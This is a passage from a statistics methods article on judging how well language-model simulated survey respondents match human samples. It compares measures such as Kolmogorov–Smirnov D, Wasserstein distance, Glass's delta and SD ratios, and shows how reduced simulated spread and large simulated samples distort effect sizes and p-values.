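The Brown–Forsythe test was significant for four of these questions (all but question 10), so not all of its 20 significant results are cases of models being too uniform. Scale explains some of the extra variation, because quantities such as days and dollars usually spread out as they grow. On question 17, the median answer is 90 days for models and 10 for people, and relative to the median, the models vary slightly less than people (60/90 against 8/10). Pooling 26 models also adds the differences between models to the variation within each one.

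Median absolute deviation can also miss variation. On question 24 it is zero for both groups because at least half of each group gave the same answer, regardless of how the others answered.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, also found models that varied more than people, this time on a rating scale. They gave twelve open models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people, who had rated from 0 to 4 how far they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel. The people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.25. All six models that reason before answering, four versions of Qwen3 and two of gpt-oss, had higher standard deviations, from 1.37 to 1.74. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and the researchers suggest that these models may have been better at recognising the false ones. The models' most common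 rating was 0, but they also gave enough high ratings to widen the spread.

### How large the differences were

With over 600 answers per question, the tests detected modest differences as well as large ones. D reached 0.50 on only four of the 23 questions with a significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov result, and the probability of superiority was above 0.80 or below 0.20 on only four of the 19 with a significant Mann–Whitney result. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments, and say that no model median or mean is "wildly divergent" from the human one. That is hard to reconcile with question 17, where the models' answers allow detention nine times as long as the human answers do.

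The direction of the differences matters as well as their size. The models allowed more time for traffic stops, detention and GPS tracking than people did. They also asked car makers to spend less on safety (a median of 5 percent of profits, versus 15 percent for people) and accepted longer bans on working for a competitor. Patel and colleagues read this as a possible lean towards governments and corporations, but they had not designed the questions to test for one. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to other respondents' answers, with d between 0.10 and 0.25.

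### Wasserstein distance

D is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, while *Wasserstein distance* is the sum of all the gaps. For sample A the gaps are 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.60. Sorting both groups of 200 from lowest to highest, pairing them in that order and averaging the absolute differences gives the same result. Turning sample A into the human sample would mean moving 120 of its 200 ratings by one point each, an average of 0.60 points per rating, so the distance is in points on the rating scale.

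When all the gaps have the same sign, Wasserstein distance equals the difference in means, as in sample B (0.24). Otherwise it is larger. Sample C's mean is 0.50 above the human mean, but its distance is 0.70. Lowering every C rating by half a point would make the means equal, but the distance would stay at 0.70 because the answers would still bunch together. For this reason, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of language models as stand-ins for people in business decisions, separates mismatches in the mean from mismatches in the spread. Changing the prompt can correct the average without making the simulated answers more varied.

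The same study uses Wasserstein distance because, unlike D, it accounts for how far apart two answers are. But like Cohen's d, it assumes equal steps between answers, and Hong and colleagues point out that many multiple-choice options have no meaningful distance between them.

Hong and colleagues raise two broader objections to distances of this kind. The first is that the choice among them can be arbitrary, and each may have peculiarities. Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, depends on the direction in which it is measured. It is infinite from the human sample to sample A, because A never uses an answer that some humans gave, but 0.42 from A to the human sample. The second objection is that a distance has no built-in threshold, so a researcher who finds a value of 0.24 cannot easily tell whether it is large.

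Comparing the distance with what chance would produce answers much of the second objection. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of randomness in language models, shuffles the group labels 999 times, subtracts the average shuffled distance from the real one and divides by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances. For two groups of 200 like the ones here, chance gives an average distance of 0.10 to 0.12. By this calculation, the distance for A is about 12 standard deviations above the chance average, for B about 2 and for C about 13.

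Another approach is to split the human sample at random and use the distance between the halves as a baseline. Proma and colleagues got 0.064 this way, and the smallest distance for any of their twelve models was 0.28, for Llama 3 70B. That model had passed the other checks. Its mean was 2.21 against 2.25 for people and its standard deviation 1.22 against 1.25, which gives a d of about −0.03, and its Mann–Whitney p-value was 0.17. A distance more than four times the human baseline shows that the shape was still wrong, much as in the two-humped sample. The halves are smaller than the full samples, so chance would produce a distance below 0.064 in the comparison with the model.

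### How the choice of measure reorders the samples

Sample C is furthest from the human scores on most of the measures, but the order of the others depends on the measure:

| Measure | Closest to the human sample | | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | A | C |
| Probability of superiority | A | B | C |
| Cohen's d | A | B | C |
| Brown–Forsythe F | B | C | A |
| Wasserstein distance | B | A | C |

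A benchmark would rank A first if it scored simulations by Cohen's d, but last if it scored them by spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D and Wasserstein distance rank the simulations in the same order, but C is 50% farther from the human sample than A by D and only about a sixth farther by Wasserstein distance.

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals among real models. They compared ten models with an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which 52 people said how many packs of instant noodles they would buy under twelve promotions. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the average number of packs, with a typical error of 0.73, but ranked fourth on Wasserstein distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best Wasserstein distance, 1.47, although its error on the average was almost twice as large as Qwen3-VL-8B's.

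Moon and colleagues also scored three simple predictors built from the human data, and two of them show how much the ranking depends on the measure. The first predicts the exact human average for each promotion, with no variation. Its error on the average is therefore zero, but its Wasserstein distance is 2.67, worse than eight of the ten models. The second ignores the promotions and always predicts the overall distribution of human answers. Its distance is 0.64, better than every model. A researcher who looked only at averages would put the first predictor at the top, even though real shoppers' answers vary.

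These results come from one small survey of people in their twenties. The promotions changed their answers only modestly, which favours a predictor that ignores promotions. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking might differ where conditions affect answers more.

### Choosing a test after seeing the results

Because the measures disagree, a researcher who runs several and reports one can often get the answer they prefer. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated a mild version of this. They compared two groups drawn from the same normal distribution with a t-test, a Welch test, a Wilcoxon test and four versions of a test that trims extreme scores. Counting the comparison as significant if any of the seven gave p < 0.05 raised the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.

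The increase is small because those tests all look for a difference in the centre and usually agree. Tests for different properties agree less often. If two groups of 200 both answered like the reference human population, the Mann–Whitney and Brown–Forsythe results would be almost unrelated, because Mann–Whitney depends on whether scores are high or low and Brown–Forsythe on how far they are from the middle. At least one of the two tests would be significant in nearly 10 percent of studies.

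Researchers who validate simulations often have the opposite incentive, because they want to find no difference. Of the five simulated samples in the first table, only C fails all three main tests. Researchers could publish A and the two-humped sample as matches by citing the Mann–Whitney test or d, B by citing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and the sample with no extremes by citing any of the three. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this, because a stricter threshold makes a non-significant result easier to get.

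Choices made before the analysis add to the problem. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated the same 85 people with 252 configurations, varying the model, its settings, the demographic details and the way of presenting the questions. The models were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini), Meta and DeepSeek. On a questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distances between simulated and human scores were mostly between 0.04 and 0.36. Two halves of the human sample typically differed by 0.05. A configuration's accuracy on this questionnaire was not significantly related to its accuracy on questions about feelings towards racial groups. Someone who tried many configurations and several measures could almost certainly find a combination that looked good.

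Reporting every test removes much of the temptation to choose the one that gives the preferred result. Patel and colleagues published all 75 results, so readers can see that question 8 differs in spread but not in direction. They corrected each test for the 25 questions but not for the use of three tests, though all their significant results would remain significant after that further correction.

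Changing the planned test is also defensible if the report shows both results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which compared GPT-4o and a Claude model with 199 people, preregistered t-tests but made rank tests its main analysis because the scores were not normally distributed. It reported both. For the comparison between groups, this replaced a question about means with one about which group tends to score higher. The polarised example shows that the two questions can have opposite answers, so a researcher should decide which one matters before generating any simulated scores.

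## What happens to effect sizes when simulated scores vary too little?

Simulated scores that vary too little shrink the pooled standard deviation, which makes Cohen's d larger. The increase depends on how little the scores vary and how many of them the researcher generates. Recent models often reproduce less than half of the human spread, so the distortion can be large.

### How much spread is missing

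In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of all 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each profile listed 14 characteristics, such as age, religion, education and job. The model answered eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion are justifiable. It answered them 30 times per profile, producing 60,360 simulated sets of answers, first with the questions in small batches and then with all of them in one prompt.

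The simulated standard deviation was smaller than the human one on all 27 questions. On average it was 24 percent of the human figure with small batches and 23 percent with a single prompt. On eight questions it was zero. For example, every simulated person said benefits fraud was never justifiable, the lowest answer on a scale from 1 to 10, while the human answers had a mean of 2.51 and a standard deviation of 2.20. The model came closest to the human spread on homosexuality, where its standard deviation was 66 to 70 percent of the human one. Lam and colleagues suggest that it recognised this as a contested issue in Singapore.

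Simulated scores also lose much of their variation in experiments. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, reran six published experiments on how people judge logos and product images, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as the participants. They tested each model with two input formats and three amounts of background information about the original study, and the average SD ratio was below 1 in all twelve combinations. Without background information, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.50. Every GPT-5.4-mini participant who saw a product with a circular logo rated its durability 7.

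In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) found a smaller loss of variation overall but a severe one at the bottom of the scale. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, 1,300 profiles that matched Korean adults on age, education, region and sex. The simulated people rated from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much) whether they could do 14 tasks without help, such as sending a file. The 6,245 real adults chose 1 in 21.5 percent of their answers about computers and 13.7 percent of those about mobile devices, while the simulated people chose it in 0.2 and 0.3 percent. Of the real people aged 60 or over with at most primary education, 86 percent chose 1 for all seven computer tasks, and no simulated person did.

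When Song and Hong converted the answers into estimates of each person's skill, the SD ratio was 0.62 for computers and 0.73 for mobile devices. A routine check of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a scale's questions, would not have revealed the reduced variation. Alpha was about 0.94 for the simulated answers and 0.94 to 0.97 for the human ones.

Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (September 2026) describes two related errors in simulated respondents, which tended to make some answers look nearly universal and to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Pew also says of the wider literature that AI estimates "understate the level of disagreement in public opinion".

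As the previous section described, the reasoning models that Proma and colleagues tested varied more than people did, and so did the pooled chatbots on a few of the questions about what is reasonable. In these cases d is too small rather than too large.

### Why the scores are narrow, and what widens them

The variance of a population's answers is the variance between the average answers of different kinds of people plus the variance among people of the same kind. A model that gives each profile its average answer reproduces only the first part. If demographic details account for 10 percent of the variance in people's answers, such a model would have an SD ratio of √0.10, or 0.32. Lam and colleagues' average ratio of 0.24 corresponds to about 6 percent of the variance.

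Song and Hong's results fit this explanation. They generated answers for 200 of their profiles three times, and the answers varied across the three occasions about a third as much as their model of the human data implied. They conclude that the model that generated the answers was almost deterministic once it had the profile.

The same mechanism could produce both of Pew's findings. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree with a statement. If a model gives everyone their group's majority answer, simulated agreement is 100 percent in the first group and 0 percent in the second. The variation inside each group disappears, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100.

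Several obvious remedies did little or nothing:

- **More randomness.** Tsai and Lai reran one experiment at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The ratings stayed narrow throughout.
- **Demographic variety.** Lam and colleagues' 14 characteristics did not prevent the collapse, and neither did Tsai and Lai's varied ages and genders.
- **Different prompts.** Song and Hong removed an instruction not to stereotype and, separately, reversed the order of the answers. The lowest answer still made up no more than 0.4 percent of the total.

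When Song and Hong added details of each person's access to devices and use of them, taken from matched real respondents, the share of lowest answers rose slightly, to about 1.3 percent, which is less than a tenth of the human figure. Twenty-five of these profiles stated that the person had not used the internet in the past month. The model chose 1 for only 17 percent of their answers about computers, compared with 78 percent for real people who reported the same. It usually gave the simulated non-users a 2, so missing information was only part of the problem.

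Showing the model earlier human results can raise or lower the SD ratio. Tsai and Lai put the original study's statistics, including means and standard deviations where available, into the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini the SD ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.40 in one format and from 0.35 to 0.49 in the other. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 0.43 to 0.28 and from 0.50 to 0.33. Topical detail can also reduce variation. Li and colleagues' privacy-focused descriptions led almost all simulated people to choose the top answer.

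### One gap, three denominators

Sample C, which is half 3s and half 4s, has a mean half a point above the human one. The standard deviation is 1.098 for the humans and 0.501 for C, and the pooled one is 0.854. The same half-point gap is therefore

- 0.5 / 1.098 = 0.46 human standard deviations;
- 0.5 / 0.854 = 0.59 pooled standard deviations;
- 0.5 / 0.501 = 1.00 simulated standard deviations.

By Cohen's labels, these run from just under medium to well over large.

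Now suppose the researcher generates 2,000 simulated people instead of 200, again half 3s and half 4s. Neither distribution has changed, but d rises to 0.86. The reason lies in the weights of the pooled variance:

s_pooled² = w × s_h² + (1 − w) × s_s², where w = (n − 1)/(n + m − 2)

With 200 people in each group, the weight on the human variance, w, is one half, so the pooled variance is midway between the human variance of 1.206 and the simulated variance of 0.251. With 200 humans and 2,000 simulated people, w is 199/2,198, or 9 percent. The pooled variance is then 0.09 × 1.206 + 0.91 × 0.250 = 0.337, and its square root, the pooled standard deviation, is 0.58. Dividing the mean difference of 0.5 by 0.58 gives a Cohen's d of 0.86.

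| Simulated people | Weight of the human variance | Pooled standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 9% | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.98 |

As the simulated sample grows, the denominator of d shifts from the human standard deviation toward the simulated one. Apart from random error, an effect size should not depend on how much data the researcher collects, but here it does. The next section covers the separate effect of sample size on p-values.

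The weights make sense when both populations have the same standard deviation, as pooling assumes. Both groups then estimate the same number, and the larger group gives the better estimate. If the populations have different spreads, the pooled figure mixes two different values, in proportions the researcher sets by choosing m.

Dividing the formula by the human variance shows how far d can go wrong. If r is the SD ratio,

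d / Glass's delta = 1 / √(w + (1 − w)r²)

When the simulated and human groups are the same size, Cohen's d is at most 41 percent larger than Glass's delta, however narrow the simulated scores are. With a very large simulated group, the ratio of d to Glass's delta approaches 1/r, where r is the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one. If the simulation kept 24 percent of the human spread, d would then be about four times as large as Glass's delta.

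In Lam and colleagues' data, simulated answers varied much less than human ones. On whether the death penalty is justifiable, the simulated mean was 5.39 and the human mean 4.70, with standard deviations of 0.64 and 2.99. They divided the difference in means by the human standard deviation and got 0.23, a small effect by Cohen's labels. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation of the 60,360 simulated and 2,012 human answers would have given 0.83, a large effect. For benefits fraud, where the simulated answers did not vary at all, the corresponding effect sizes are −0.69 and −3.8.

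This also affects benchmarks that score simulations by d. Under Li and colleagues' formula, sample C would get 71 out of 100 with 200 simulated people and 57 with 2,000, so a research team could raise its score by generating fewer answers.

### When each group uses its own spread

Even without pooling, a narrow spread can enlarge d when a group's scores are compared with a fixed value, because d is then the distance of the group's mean from that value divided by the group's own standard deviation. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compares judgments with the midpoint of a rating scale. GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) judged a hypothetical person who had reasoned, in line with the base rates, that someone in a job such as surgeon was more likely to be a man. The human judgments came from a study published in 2019.

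The human judgments had a mean of 2.28 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives a d of 1.22 from the midpoint of 4. GPT-4o's judgments had a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of 0.33, which gives a d of 6.69. Measured by d, GPT-4o's judgments were more than five times as extreme as people's. But GPT-4o's mean was 2.19 points below the midpoint and the human mean was 1.72 points below it, a difference of only 27 percent. Dividing both distances by the human standard deviation gives 1.55 for GPT-4o and 1.22 for people.

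According to the abstract, the models condemn such people more than humans do. The raw means support this for GPT-4o, but the gap between them is much smaller than the two d values suggest. The d of 6.69 mostly reflects GPT-4o's consistency, since nearly all its answers fell well below the midpoint while the human answers were spread out.

Vitali and Banaji gave no d for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its answers hardly varied. This was sensible, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes d unstable as well as large. Suppose 99 of 100 answers are 2 and one is 3. The standard deviation is 0.10, and the distance from a midpoint of 4 gives a d of about −20. If one more answer changes from 2 to 3, d becomes about −14. But omitting d removes the most uniform model from the comparison, and its uniformity is a finding. Reporting the mean and standard deviation would still show readers the model's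 average answer and how little its answers varied.

### What to report instead

If a paper reports both means, both standard deviations and both sample sizes, readers can compute d with any denominator, but the researcher still has to choose which d to report first. The table compares the options, with the pooled d for two sizes of the simulated group.

| Sample | Gap in points | Glass's delta | SD ratio | Probability of superiority | d, 200 simulated | d, 2,000 simulated |
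|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (narrower) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B (slightly higher) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C (narrower and higher) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

Only the pooled d changes with the number of simulated people, and only for sample C. Sample B's scores vary nearly as much as the human scores, so the choice of denominator hardly changes its d.

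**Glass's delta with the SD ratio** separates the error in the mean from the error in the spread, which the pooled d combines. Sample C's mean is 0.46 human standard deviations too high, and its spread is 46 percent of the human spread (the matching figures are a coincidence). Glass's delta uses the human standard deviation as its unit for every model, so it is suitable for ranking them. Tsai and Lai, and Lam and colleagues, both standardised their gaps this way. Delta should be reported with the ratio, because sample A would look perfect on delta alone, with a value of 0.

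The method depends heavily on the human data. Tsai and Lai could use it for only three of their six experiments, because the original papers for the other three did not report the standard deviations they needed. With 20 human respondents, the estimate of the human standard deviation is typically off by about 16 percent, and the error carries over to delta. Delta also depends on who was surveyed. If the respondents were students who mostly agreed with one another, with a standard deviation of 0.7, sample C's half-point gap would give a delta of 0.71 instead of 0.46.

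The SD ratio has limits too. It is 1.00 for the two-humped sample, even though that sample's shape is clearly wrong. It also depends partly on the mean, because scores cannot vary much when their mean is near the end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation cannot exceed √((mean − 1)(5 − mean)), which is 2 when the mean is 3 but 0.62 when the mean is 4.9. On Lam and colleagues' benefits fraud question, the simulated mean is exactly 1, so the standard deviation must be zero, and the error in spread follows from the error in the mean.

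**Raw scale points** need no denominator. Anyone who knows the questionnaire can understand a gap of half a point on a five-point scale, and neither the simulated spread nor the sample size affects it. The raw gap is the clearest number to report for a single familiar question, but it works badly for comparing questions with different scales. In Lam and colleagues' small-batch results, the simulated mean was 1.88 points too high on divorce, which has a scale from 1 to 10, and 1.24 points too high on whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees, which has a scale from 0 to 2. In human standard deviations the gaps are 0.66 and 1.51, so the asylum error is more serious even though its raw gap is smaller.

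**The probability of superiority** doesn't require equal steps between scores or a standard deviation, so it can be calculated even when one group's scores are all identical. Vitali and Banaji needed such a measure in another experiment, which tested whether question order affected models' probability estimates. In one order, all 210 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's final estimates were 100 percent. Vitali and Banaji reported a rank-biserial correlation of 0.74 for the effect of order, equivalent to a probability of superiority of 0.87.

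In that example, Claude's median estimate was 100 percent in one order and 95 percent in the other, a small difference that looks large because the estimates barely overlapped. Low variation therefore inflates the probability of superiority as well, though only mildly when just one group varies too little. If scores are normal, a half-point gap between the humans and an equally varied simulation gives a probability of 0.63, and the same gap with C's standard deviation gives 0.66. When both groups are simulated, the probability can approach 1 for a trivial gap.

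The best default for comparing simulated with human scores is to report Glass's delta, the SD ratio and the gap in points. The probability of superiority is also useful when the scale's steps may not be equal or the human scores are very skewed.

### Treatment effects inside a simulation

Researchers also run whole experiments on simulated people. They show one simulated group a new advertisement and another group the old one, for example, and compare the effect with the one in a human experiment. Both groups are now narrow, so no human score enters the denominator. If the SD ratio is the same in both groups,

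simulated d / human d = (simulated effect in points / human effect in points) / SD ratio

Cohen's d divides the difference between group means by the standard deviation. If simulated scores have half the standard deviation of human scores, a simulation that reproduces the human difference in points will have twice the human d. A matching d would mean that the simulated difference is half as large in points.

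One of Tsai and Lai's experiments is a case of the second kind. In the original study, people rated brands with more descriptive logos as more authentic (5.89 versus 4.82, a gap of 1.07 points). GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 6.42 and 6.20, a gap of 0.23. Tsai and Lai describe the simulated effect size as close to the human benchmark because they measured both with η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in ratings that the experimental condition accounts for. η² was 0.082 for the model and 0.091 for people.

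For two groups of equal size, d is about 2√(F/N), where F is the published test statistic and N is the total number of participants. This gives 0.59 for the model and 0.63 for people. But the human d implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, while the model's was about 0.4. Divided by the human standard deviation, the simulated difference between groups is only 0.13. The model reproduced about a fifth of the human difference and about a fifth of the human spread, so the two values of d are nearly equal.

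Too little variation in scores also distorts comparisons between models. In another of these experiments, both models rated safety-related products as more useful than neutral ones, by 1.08 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.98 for GPT-5.4-mini. The η² values were 0.90 and 0.68, which correspond to d values of about 5.9 and 2.9. Since the effects were nearly the same size in points, most of the difference in d comes from GPT-4o-mini's more uniform ratings.

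Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4 to replicate more than 150 published psychology experiments, and most of the replicated effects were larger than the original human ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also reports that language models tend to overestimate experimental effect sizes. These effect sizes are standardised, so reduced spread in the simulated scores could account for some of the excess even where the models did not exaggerate the raw difference between group means. Distinguishing reduced spread from an exaggerated difference requires the means and standard deviations from both the simulated and the human experiment.

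Too little spread does not always inflate effect sizes, because a simulation can shrink the difference between conditions proportionally more than the spread. When Tsai and Lai gave GPT-5.4-mini the original results of the logo experiment, it produced a significant effect in the right direction, but η² was only 0.048 in one format and 0.034 in the other, about half the human value or less.

Inflated effect sizes can lead to human studies that are too small. Suppose a new advertisement has a true effect of 0.2 human standard deviations, and a pilot with simulated people reproduces the effect in points but only half the standard deviation. The pilot gives a d of 0.4, which suggests that about 100 people per group are enough for 80 percent power. The human study needs 393 per group, and with 100 its power would be about 29 percent. Dividing the simulated effect in points by a standard deviation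 from earlier human data on the same question would have given the right sample size.

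## How much evidence does a simulated sample of any size provide?

A researcher can simulate any number of answers, but past a certain point extra answers add almost nothing to a comparison with people, because the number of humans limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. Repeated answers from one model measure how that model answers, which may differ from how the public does.

### A p-value that depends on the researcher's choice

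Suppose a model's answers follow sample B's proportions, however many the researcher generates. The simulated mean is then always 0.24 above the human mean, and D is always 0.08. The table compares simulated samples of different sizes with the same 200 humans. The p-values come from Smirnov's formula for D and Welch's t-test for the means.

| Simulated people | D needed for significance | p for D = 0.08 | Difference in means needed | p for a difference of 0.24 |
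|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.215 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.136 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.101 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 0.096 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.002 |

The model and the humans are the same in every row, but the p-value for the means ranges from 0.17 to 0.002. Each p-value depends partly on the model and partly on how many simulated answers the researcher generated.

Most of the change happens early. The standard error of the difference in means is

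√(s_h²/n + s_s²/m)

and generating more simulated answers shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on the humans. With 200 of them it leaves a standard error of at least 0.078, so no difference below about 0.15 can be significant. The threshold for D behaves the same way, because (n+m)/(nm) equals 1/n + 1/m. By Smirnov's formula, a D of 0.08 cannot reach significance with fewer than about 290 humans, even against unlimited simulated answers.

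When human and simulated scores are equally spread, ten simulated answers per human bring the standard error of the difference in means within 5 percent of its limit. Fewer are needed when the simulated scores are less spread out than the human ones. With 200 answers like sample C's, the standard error is within 10 percent of the limit.

### Significance without a difference that matters

No such limit applies when both groups are very large. The thesis *Investigating Statistical vs. Practical Significance of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Two-Sample Test* grew out of a large data set of soil salinity measurements, where the test had so much power that it found statistically significant differences between distributions that did not differ in any practical sense. The thesis used resampling to estimate the test's power for differences of various sizes, and found that power can become very high when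 samples are large.

If the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups of 100,000 is one percentage point, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov D is 0.01 and p is about 0.0001. Few surveys have 100,000 human respondents, but a researcher comparing two models or two prompts can generate that many answers for each.

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked twelve language models to judge patients whose own behaviour may have contributed to their illness. To check whether the format mattered, they asked the questions once in a single long conversation and once in separate prompts. The Mann–Whitney test found a significant difference between the two formats in 72 percent of 130 comparisons. They attribute this largely to the test's power with 80 to 240 answers per group.

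That explanation is only partly convincing. The two formats differed by 0.44 points on average on the five-point questions and by 0.56 points on the seven-point ones, both larger gaps than sample B's. The share of answers that left the choice of patient to chance also fell from 83 to 64 percent when the questions were asked separately. The study's main conclusions held in both formats, which readers can judge from the sizes of the differences but not from the number of significant results.

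### Repeated answers are not new respondents

The usual p-values assume that each score is an independent draw from the population the researcher wants to describe. Two hundred randomly chosen people satisfy this assumption. Two hundred runs of one prompt are also independent draws, but from the answers that this model would give to this prompt. All 200 runs therefore count as evidence about whether GPT-5.5, asked in this way, answers differently from people. They provide much less evidence about language models in general, and they do not replace 200 people as evidence about a public.

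In the extreme case, some runs are exact copies of others. Researchers often draw each simulated person's age, sex, education and other traits from census-like distributions, so the same profile can come up twice. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), which used GPT-4.1-mini, points out that duplicate profiles produce identical prompts. If the model always picks its most probable answer, the replies are identical too, and the study has in effect interviewed one person several times. Adding randomness to the model's choices avoids exact copies.

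However, it does not make the answers diverse. Hosseini and colleagues put each question to each configuration ten times per scenario, at the standard randomness setting of 1, and measured how often a configuration gave its most common answer. The median across configurations was between 63 and 84 percent, depending on the question. Choosing at random would give about 20 percent on a five-point scale and 14 percent on a seven-point one.

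Answers can also look varied while carrying little new information. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models from 2024 or 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b) about a physician who had either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it. Each simulated person gave 28 ratings, and every batch of 200 simulated people contained at least 151 different patterns of ratings. Yet changing the simulated person's age by almost 16 years moved the average rating of the physician's motives by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale. Wu and Dreher conclude that further answers from one model are repeated samples from one system, not additional independent respondents.

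Describing the simulated people in more detail can add variety, but only of the kinds the researcher thought to include. NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for marketing researchers, notes that such variety leaves out the unforeseen effects that a human sample would reveal.

Repeating a question to simulated people is also useful for checking their consistency. People sometimes change their answers when a survey repeats a question, and a simulation should do so about as often. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) therefore compares how often real and simulated people give the same answer again, and counts agreement above the human level as excess consistency. Kutzner and colleagues apply the same standard, so a simulated person who answers more consistently than real people also fails.

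### The design effect

Survey statisticians have long dealt with respondents who resemble one another, such as pupils from the same school. The *design effect* is the factor by which this resemblance multiplies the variance of an average. Suppose several models each answer a question k times. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between the models' own averages, so that the remaining 1 − ρ is variation within a model. If σ² is the total variance, the average of one model's k answers has variance

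σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/k. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average. It equals the number of answers divided by the design effect.

The reasonableness study had this structure. For each question, it compared answers from about 250 people with 520 model answers, 20 from each of 26 models. For several invented values of ρ, the table shows how many independent answers those 520 would be equivalent to, and how large D would have to be against 250 humans to reach significance.

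| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | D needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 108 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 50 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 16.2 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 | 0.28 |

If ρ were 0.8, the 520 answers would provide about as much evidence as 32 independent ones. Asking each model 2,000 times instead of 20 would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of models divided by ρ, here 32.5. For a single model the limit is 1.25, so a thousand answers from one model provide about as much evidence as one independent answer about how language models in general respond.

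These figures are rough for two reasons. The formula is for averages, so applying it to D assumes that the answers cluster equally strongly at every point on the scale. The formula also treats the 26 models as unrelated, although some come from the same developer and many learned from similar text. If most of them share an error, a calculation based on the differences between models cannot reveal it. Researchers who have the individual answers can estimate ρ for each question instead of guessing it.

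The same reasoning applies to repeated answers from one simulated person. Lam and colleagues' 60,360 sets of answers came from 2,012 profiles, thirty from each. If answers from the same profile had a ρ of 0.9, again an invented figure, the 60,360 sets would provide as much evidence as about 2,230 independent ones, little more than the number of profiles.

### Testing models instead of answers

One remedy is to count each model as a single observation. Hosseini and colleagues base their statistical claims on the averages of their 19 configurations, because counting ten nearly identical replies as ten observations would overstate significance. They still report some tests on individual answers, but check that the same pattern appears in the configuration averages.

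One of their results shows how much this matters. In each scenario the model decided whether a scarce treatment should go to a patient who had never smoked, to an otherwise identical patient who had, or to one of them at random. The models chose the non-smoker in 23 percent of trials when the treatment was a hip replacement and in 12 percent when it was a lung cancer drug. Each scenario had at least 570 trials, so a test that treated the trials as independent would give a p-value below 0.00001. But a comparison of the hip, lung and kidney scenarios across configurations gave p = 0.83. Much of the gap came from two configurations. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85 percent of hip trials and in none of the others, and DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning went from 33 to 73 percent. The difference is real for those two configurations but provides little evidence about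 the other 17.

This approach reduces statistical power. To test the effect of extended reasoning, Hosseini and colleagues compared the seven models that could answer with and without it, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Seven pairs have only 128 possible combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. They got this value for one question, on which reasoning raised the average rating by 0.56 points. No effect, however strong, could have met a stricter threshold, such as one corrected for testing ten questions. The 19 configurations are also not fully independent, since they come from twelve models by five developers.

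Wu and Dreher treat models as a sample in another way. They estimated the same quantity separately for each of their five language models and pooled the estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true value to differ between studies, or here between language models. This analysis yields a *prediction interval*, the range in which the estimate for another language model of the same kind would probably fall.

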